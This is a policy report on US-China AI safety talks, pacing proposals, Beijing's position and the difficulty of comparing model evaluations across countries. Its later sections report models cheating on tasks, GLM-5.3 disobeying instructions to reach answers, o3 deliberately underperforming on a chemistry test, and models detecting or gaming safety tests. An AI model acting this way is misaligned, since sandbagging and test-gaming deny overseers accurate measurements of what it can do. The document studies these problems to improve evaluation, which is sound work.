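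Trump's position is compatible with Bessent's, because a warning line between two countries is not a global rule. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen in November, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, he also called for cooperation on super intelligence at the meeting. The ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. This evidence suggests that Trump objects to binding international rules but tolerates Bessent's narrower project.

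Even if all three of the sceptics' premises are true, an American lead in AI would not protect Americans from a Chinese company's accident, and refusing to discuss testing would not make that accident less likely. McGuire accepts part of this point. According to VOA, he said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence between them, which is the main benefit that Chan and Bresnick hope for.

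Harding warns that a stable relationship would serve Beijing if it held back American responses while Chinese pressure continued. By his reasoning, the dialogue could have that effect if officials postponed a sanction or a chip rule to keep it going. The new chip controls are evidence against this so far, but they are only one decision, made less than two months after the dialogue began.

### A step towards limits

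In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatories, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly concerned about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

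The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague, and suggested that the writers might have had the political climate in mind, since Washington had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI weeks earlier.

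They ask for an international effort because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer a slower, safer pace, but each can win the market by racing if the other slows down, and loses it by slowing down if the other races. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and they end up in a race that neither wanted. The same reasoning applies to two countries.

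Such a dilemma is easier to escape if each side can see what the other is doing and both can agree on when to slow down. Shared tests would help them agree, because governments could tie a slowdown to a measured capability, such as the ability to do AI research unaided. This is why people who want limits care about talks on testing.

The dilemma may be less strict than the theory suggests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this weakens the usual claim that the companies cannot leave the race.

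Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument for pacing from within the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on alignment.

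His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as some bank supervisors sit alongside a bank's staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and with close attention to verification.

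Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and Amodei does not insist that the steps happen strictly in order.

Amodei agrees with much of the sceptics' view of China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He also thought a global agreement on pace was "unlikely".

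In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomes the incident channel and wants more coordination with China on safety, but insists on "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The sceptics want to keep the lead over China for its own sake, whereas Amodei wants to use part of it for safety. His position is coherent for Washington, but it gives Beijing little reason to join, because he is asking China to coordinate with countries that intend to keep it as far behind them as they can.

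Amodei told the Security Council on 23 September that governments should begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with the alerts, which is understandable because neither has to give anything up or admit inspectors to set up a warning line.

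### From a joint declaration to a halt

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, go much further than Amodei. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. The halt might last for decades, until researchers know how to build such a system safely.

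The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. The FRONTIER Act would begin to regulate developers at 100 times that limit. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

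The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Its developer could then train it without reaching even the threshold for monitoring.

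Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is close to accepting this. They therefore sketch six stages by which the two countries might get there, and describe them as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial transparency | The two heads of state declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Their governments start tracking chips and researching verification. |
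| 2. Communication | Senior AI and cyber officials get secure lines to each other. Each country confidentially describes its most consequential systems every year, and gives notice of very large training runs and deployments. |
| 3. Commitments | The two governments negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and try out ways of checking how chips are used. |
| 4. A formal agreement | The full agreement takes effect, with other countries taking part. |
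| 5. Research during the halt | Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for misuse, unemployment and concentrations of power. |
| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it with the solutions found during the halt. |

By December 2026, Washington and Beijing had the beginnings of the communication line in stage 2, but not the joint declaration in stage 1. The closest they had to a declaration was the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues say their proposed promise on cyberattacks builds on it. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects is not one of the stages, but it resembles a preparation that Scher and colleagues recommend now, which is to work with China on evaluation standards and open-weight models for risks such as biological weapons.

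Testing has a larger role once the full agreement is in force. An international technical body would evaluate the models that countries trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change those limits. Governments might learn which tests the body had run and receive a summary of the results, but they could not access another country's model without its owner's consent. The annual reports in stage 2 would similarly cover a system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its weights or algorithms.

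Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. It would mean giving up the American lead and the benefits of more capable AI, and it would burden industry and financial markets, risk leaks during inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. It would also allow countries, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb the hardware of anyone who tried to build superintelligence. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. Readers who think extinction is far less likely, or who expect developers to solve alignment along the way, will find the drawbacks much too great.

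Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more personal objection to Amodei's campaign for pacing. He agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for it to slow down. He also doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei can answer that he is asking for outside evaluators and legislation, and the employees had addressed their request to the government. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the terms he proposes, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about the danger.

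Beijing can make the same objection about the United States, since slowing frontier AI development may look like a way to keep the country ahead if it is already leading. In September, the Chinese foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Because both governments oppose a slowdown, openly presenting talks on testing as the first stage of one could cause them to fail.

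Scher and colleagues reply that the early stages require little and are useful in themselves, and that leaders will want to go further once they understand the danger. Events in 2026 give this reply limited support. After the attack on Hugging Face, the two governments agreed to warn each other of incidents, but neither moved towards limits on development. The steps after a hotline seem to need leaders much more worried than Trump and Xi have so far appeared.

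### Success by September 2027

None of these groups has published a test for the dialogue's first year, but their arguments imply fairly definite ones.

| View | Success after a year | Failure after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow exchange | Officials have compared recent incidents, safety practices and assessments of risk, and the incident channel works | The dialogue lapses after a session or two, as it did after Geneva |
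| Sceptics | Chip controls are intact, China has kept its earlier promises, and Washington has promised nothing it cannot verify | Washington has given up controls or leverage in return for a statement |
| Step towards limits | The two governments have begun joint work on verification, or give each other notice of very large training runs | The talks continue, but nobody is developing the means to slow down |

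A narrow exchange would need to achieve little to count as a success. The experts who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit thought a first exchange of information would show that both countries were serious, and Sisson said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. If that exchange takes place and the chip controls stay as they are, most of the sceptics' conditions will also be met.

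Scher and colleagues regard advance notice of training runs as an early way to build confidence, since a government that knows about a large run is less likely to mistake it for preparation for an attack. By Harding's standards, though, giving notice would be a loss for the United States unless Washington could check the notices Beijing sent in return, because China would learn what American companies were about to build and might give nothing reliable back.

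## What Beijing wants from the talks

The Chinese government has explained its aims for the dialogue mainly in short answers at press briefings, usually from Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman. In his main answers, in May and September 2026, he discussed Beijing's terms for talks and its view of what AI is for, but did not mention testing models before release.

### The official position

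Beijing wants the talks to cover AI's development as well as its dangers. In May, Guo said China and the United States should talk because, as two leading AI powers, they need to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, Xinhua reported. The topics Bessent has raised are all dangers, including biological weapons in the hands of private groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

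On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and that the talks with Washington were one useful route, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also described the talks as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but did not explain what those terms require of talks about AI. Judging by China's other complaints, they probably mean that Beijing will not accept lectures on American rules, considers restrictions on its companies unfair, and expects something in return for whatever it discloses.

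Bessent has given Beijing some reason to suspect that the United States wants to teach China its own testing practices without learning from China's. In an interview that Reuters reported in May, he said that the United States would build "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then spread them around the world. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) quotes the remark as evidence of an ambition to set global norms. In November, Bessent used the phrase "best practices" again to describe what the two countries would exchange on testing.

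Guo argued on 15 September that the UN should have a central role because no country or company can find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese experts add that most countries now have no say. Of the UN's 193 members, only 7 had joined all seven of the major recent initiatives on AI governance and 118 had joined none, according to UN figures in World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Beijing's support for a central UN role puts it at odds with Trump, who rejects global rules, but it need not block a bilateral exchange, and Guo presented the two as compatible.

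Beijing also says that people must keep control of AI, and Xi repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen. The principle is hard to apply in the armed forces, where speed matters. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

### Why Beijing rejects a slowdown

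Two days after Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace itself, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports his reason, which is that AI's development affects the well-being of all humanity, so countries should advance it together. According to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*, the reporter had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, so Guo was responding to that accusation as well as to Amodei's proposal.

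The Russian newspaper Vedomosti, citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing fears Washington will use AI safety to justify new restrictions on Chinese developers. Amodei did nothing to ease that fear when he called in his essay for both a slower pace and tighter chip controls.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two governments also understand the race differently. In his view, Americans tend to expect the winner to take everything, while Beijing assumes that if the United States wins, Chinese industry will soon catch up, as it did in electric cars and smartphones. The Russian technology site iXBT cites Chan alongside Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who told a conference in January that the internet began in America but China later led in consumer applications. If Chan is right, coming second worries Beijing less than it would worry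 Washington. A pause while China is behind would still be bad for it, because it would keep China from catching up.

Beijing does acknowledge the danger. On 15 September reporters asked Guo to expand on his answer, and he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, they also asked about biological weapons. Guo did not address those directly but promised to prevent abuse and pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had issued the day before. According to Vedomosti, the new version warns that AI could make cyberattacks larger and more sophisticated.

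### Scholars and companies

Chinese scholars are freer than Guo to say what a deal might involve. The Fudan commentary, by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, appeared ten days after Trump left Beijing. It argues that the two countries share an interest in keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, and that regular contact is useful even while broad cooperation isn't possible. It also describes chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks about AI, linking the two issues more bluntly than any official statement on the dialogue does.

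The World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of the Chinese government's annual internet conference in Wuzhen, has published two more detailed reports. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led both, but the writing groups came from Chinese institutions. The second, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), includes contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and a research academy with government ties, along with several European safety specialists. No American AI developer took part. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any country, so it is best read as advice that people close to the Chinese state were willing to put their names to.

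The 2025 report is largely political. It calls for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. The 2026 report is much more practical, and would have countries cooperate on evaluations in steps:

1. They compare methods and run joint evaluations, including attacks on models by testers under controlled conditions.
2. They explore whether each can accept the other's results.

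It proposes checking safety commitments at three levels, first through paper records, then through the behaviour of models, and finally through technical methods such as proofs from the hardware. It also proposes specialist contact points in each country for incidents.

The comparison of methods closely resembles the exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects. No Chinese official has confirmed that such an exchange is on the agenda, but this report suggests the idea would have support among Chinese laboratories and technical institutes.

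Chinese companies' more immediate interest is computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the top AI firms want American chips for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do, while security officials consider it dangerous to depend on American chips. The officials prevailed in the spring. Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. The Fudan paper explains that Beijing disliked the American conditions. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials feared someone might tamper with them.

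### Chips and the talks

Washington says it can discuss AI safety with China while restricting China's access to chips. After the New York talks in September, Jamieson Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment had not been part of the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

China's commerce ministry described the same meeting as part of the trade talks. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and would continue to follow up there (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

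On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after Biden and Xi agreed in Lima to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, Beijing condemned new American chip controls. *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (People's Daily, 2024) quotes the commerce ministry accusing Washington of "saying one thing and doing another". The Lima understanding survived the dispute, and the Fudan paper still called it a milestone eighteen months later. The official dialogue lapsed soon after the dispute, but the change of administration in Washington is enough to explain that.

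Relations were also tense when the presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent developer with Chinese founders (The Standard, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). On 5 August, China tightened controls on exports of drone parts and punished several US organisations in response to a series of American restrictions, some of them on AI and chips (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026). Seven weeks later, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, although Washington had refused to discuss chip controls.

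An American rule of 16 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that such a data centre will use their chips to serve companies based in China. The Commerce Department said it had acted at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, runs the Treasury, so he was also involved in the restriction.

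The next day, Beijing said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Yet Xi met Trump on 19 November as planned and asked for closer coordination on AI risks. Bessent told CNBC that the limits on advanced chips would stay, in the same interview where he announced the understanding on military AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On 24 November, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. The suspension now ends on 27 January 2027 (Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026)), so Beijing can still threaten to restore the controls.

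Chip disputes have not so far stopped the two governments from agreeing to talk about AI. This doesn't show that the talks are insulated from trade, because there has been almost no technical work for a dispute to interrupt. The working session due in November would have been a better test, but nobody has reported one, and the chip rule may be part of the reason.

Military talks have a longer record. American and Chinese naval officers meet regularly under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, during the chip dispute, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these meetings had stopped for twenty months after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 (UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda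 for maritime working groups in 2027*). A technical exchange on AI might continue despite another chip rule but be suspended in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Status, delay and fear at home

Sceptics think Beijing values the talks mainly for side benefits, such as status. Bessent called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", which the Fudan paper described as the first public American admission that China was a peer. The paper gave this more weight than his statement that China was "substantially behind". If recognition is the aim, Beijing got much of it when the presidents announced the dialogue, so it has less reason to put effort into the meetings that follow.

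The talks could also help Beijing delay new US export controls, as each friendly meeting on AI would give the White House a reason to put off the next restriction. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best hope of doing so. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for stricter controls from January.

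The talks did not stop November's controls, and some Chinese scholars never expected them to. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said the Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice to compete and that Chinese people should not harbour "excessive illusions". The H200 episode also complicates the sceptics' case, because a government that only wanted American chips would have let its companies buy the ones on offer.

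The main reply to the sceptics is that Chinese authorities began addressing catastrophic AI risks for their own reasons. Zhang and colleagues cite three steps from 2025. In February, a national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China needed early warning and emergency response for AI. In September, regulators added preventing loss of control to the principles of their AI safety framework, which also covers the risk of AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

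In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

All of these steps date from 2025, when Beijing had no official AI dialogue with Washington, so it can hardly have taken them to gain an advantage in one. They are also modest. The safety framework is guidance without legal force, and the Shanghai framework is a voluntary model for companies.

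Lee describes a newer fear that gives Beijing a direct interest in the talks. Chinese officials at first dismissed the reported powers of Anthropic's Mythos model as hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that the reports were true, and that American companies might build very capable hacking tools and keep them from Chinese users, while China's telephone networks and logistics systems stayed exposed to anyone who got hold of the tools. Beijing therefore has good reason to ask how Americans test such models, though it may also want slower chip controls.

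### Where the Western and Chinese views part

Both governments say they want to prevent accidents and misuse. Their disagreements, and those among their experts, come down to four points.

1. **Whether the two countries can measure capabilities and weaknesses alike.** Bessent has talked of spreading American practices. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report wants countries to develop tests jointly, because the same model can look safe or dangerous depending on the categories of risk and the tasks that testers choose.
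2. **What they can share safely.** American sceptics fear that China will learn how to close the gap. The conference's 2025 report asks for an orderly flow of algorithms, computing power and data to countries that are behind, which is close to what American export controls exist to prevent. Beijing has its own fear of tampering, as its reaction to the H200 conditions showed.
3. **What they can promise about release.** Some Western researchers and companies hope that shared tests will lead to limits on development. Beijing rejects a slowdown and speaks of "open and inclusive" development, and Trump does not want one either. Any promise would have to concern particular dangerous models.
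4. **Whether each can believe the other's warnings and claims.** Harding wants Washington to distrust any Chinese commitment it cannot verify or enforce. China's commerce ministry made its own charge of bad faith in 2024, and by November 2026 it was accusing Washington of breaking the presidents' understandings.

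## Measuring capabilities and weaknesses across countries

In July 2026, CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a score of 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same test.

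The three-point difference is larger than the stated margin, and neither publication explains it, though the same American agency helped produce both. It hardly matters to anyone's view of GLM-5.2. American and Chinese testers would have more to disagree about, because they have no agreed procedure. They would probably agree on which of two models was stronger if the gap was large, but they would be unlikely to agree on an exact score, or on how many months one country is behind, unless they had settled the set-up beforehand.

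### Where two tests can diverge

A product name often covers several versions of a model. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not weakened the model.

Safeguards are the bigger complication in testing American models. CAISI tested the capabilities of versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A Chinese institute that bought ordinary access would run into those safeguards, and would underestimate a model's capabilities if it counted each refusal as a failure. American testers can avoid this problem with Chinese open-weight models by downloading them.

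A model's score also depends on the software around it, which testers call a harness. The harness passes information to the model, carries out the model's actions and may help it keep track of earlier steps. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model retains.

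Both scores are correct. A government should use the first to rank models, because the conditions are equal, and the second to judge what a determined user could get out of Astra. If Washington reported one score and Beijing the other, they would appear to disagree about the model even though they had the same evidence.

Elicitation can shift a score by a smaller amount, but still enough to change a ranking. Z.ai recommends a mathematics prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used it and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Testers also limit how much text a model may read and write, measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. For several tests, CAISI's limit is a million "weighted" tokens, a sum in which output counts in full and the various kinds of input count for much less. A tester who allowed a million unweighted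 tokens would be setting a different limit.

The language of a test can change its result. In late 2025, CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had also added questions since its previous report, and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores.

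### How to score a model that cheats

METR, an American research group, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

Cheating here means reaching a passing result by a route the task does not allow. A tester can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Counting it as a failure always gives the lowest time horizon, and counting it as a success gives the highest. None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case a failing mark understates its ability, or it might have cheated because it couldn't do the task. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current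 tasks, so only one of the three estimates, 11.3 hours, falls within the range it trusts.

Chinese models raise the same difficulty. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, told Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the researchers' warning that a test that records only success could miss this behavior.

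Irregular also reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks "at least once". Counting a single success as completion is lenient but reasonable for a defender, since an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). One government could therefore record a set of runs as "10% reliable" while another records the same runs as "solved".

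### What ten attempts can show

UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. One version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. These results do not by themselves show that the second version was twice as good.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected each result. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

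(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If one version of a model completes an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 11 to 60%. For a version that succeeds in 6 of 10, the interval is about 31 to 83%. These results show that both versions can complete the attack, though not every time, but they do not establish that one is better. If the two were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%.

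The interval also accounts only for chance. It assumes independent attempts and the same set-up, so it can't correct for differences in harness or prompt.

In July, the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same kind of attack. The simulation, which they call The Last Ones, has 32 steps across roughly 20 computers and would take an expert about 20 hours. It has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

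| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2 to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, one version | 3 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, the other version | 6 | 31 to 83% |
| Best result cited by UK AISI and CAISI | 7 | 40 to 89% |

Even a difference of 1 success against 6 falls just short of statistical significance. Partial progress is better evidence that Kimi K3 is behind. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Testers learn more from each attempt if they record how far the model got as well as whether it finished.

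### Why a failed test does not prove a limit

A success shows that a model can do a task, provided it had not already seen the answer, but a failure is weaker evidence, most often because of weak elicitation. The effect can be large. Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 suggested limits that disappeared with another harness. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, UK AISI cautions that it had not tuned open-weight models for its cyber tests and that a failure does not show which ability was missing. The same caution applies to Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, where it did not gain full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted at the time.

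A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document saying that models that did too well on a chemistry test would not be deployed. In some runs, o3 deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers had built the situation to see whether this could happen, so it provides little evidence of how often models hold back in ordinary tests. Still, a government worried about chemical weapons would want to rule out sandbagging before trusting a low score from a rival.

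Some models can detect that they are being tested. Neo Research found this in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The DeepSeek model's written reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

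A model's ability to recognise tests affects propensity evaluations most, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Recognising a test affects a capability score only if the model then performs below its ability. Bengio and colleagues call such behaviour a major practical challenge for safety testing, and want independent testers to have secure access to models so that they can investigate it.

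The two governments can therefore exchange a statement like "this model completed this attack under these conditions" much more safely than "this model cannot do it". The second statement would need evidence that testers had tried hard to elicit the capability, and even then it would soon be out of date.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Officials usually want one number, such as "eight months behind". CAISI (2026) arrived at that one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, with a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

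1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

CAISI fits these values to all its results, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve around 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model that scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was GPT-5 from eight months earlier.

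The method combines uneven skills into a single measure of ability. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one competition and 96% on another, where the two tied. It was much weaker on a set of hacking puzzles, where it solved 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, and on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI gave five fields equal weight. A Chinese institute that gave more weight to mathematics would find a smaller gap with the same data.

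DeepSeek's choice of tests had this effect. CAISI says V4 Pro looks about equal to two-month-old American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI committed to its own tests before it saw the results, which is good protection against picking tests that favor one's own side. It also used some tests that no developer could have trained on, including PortBench, but PortBench is secret, so nobody in Beijing can repeat the result.

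DeepSeek described its model more modestly than its benchmark table suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's paper as putting the model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The larger dispute is over whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. CAISI's chart shows American models pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index by the independent company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

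Estimates for cyber skills are closer together but still differ. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched an American model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. For its successor, GLM-5.3, NIST estimated a lag of around four months, according to The Straits Times, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer one using an index by the research group Epoch AI.

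| Measured by | Chinese model | Subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's benchmarks, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months, by release dates |
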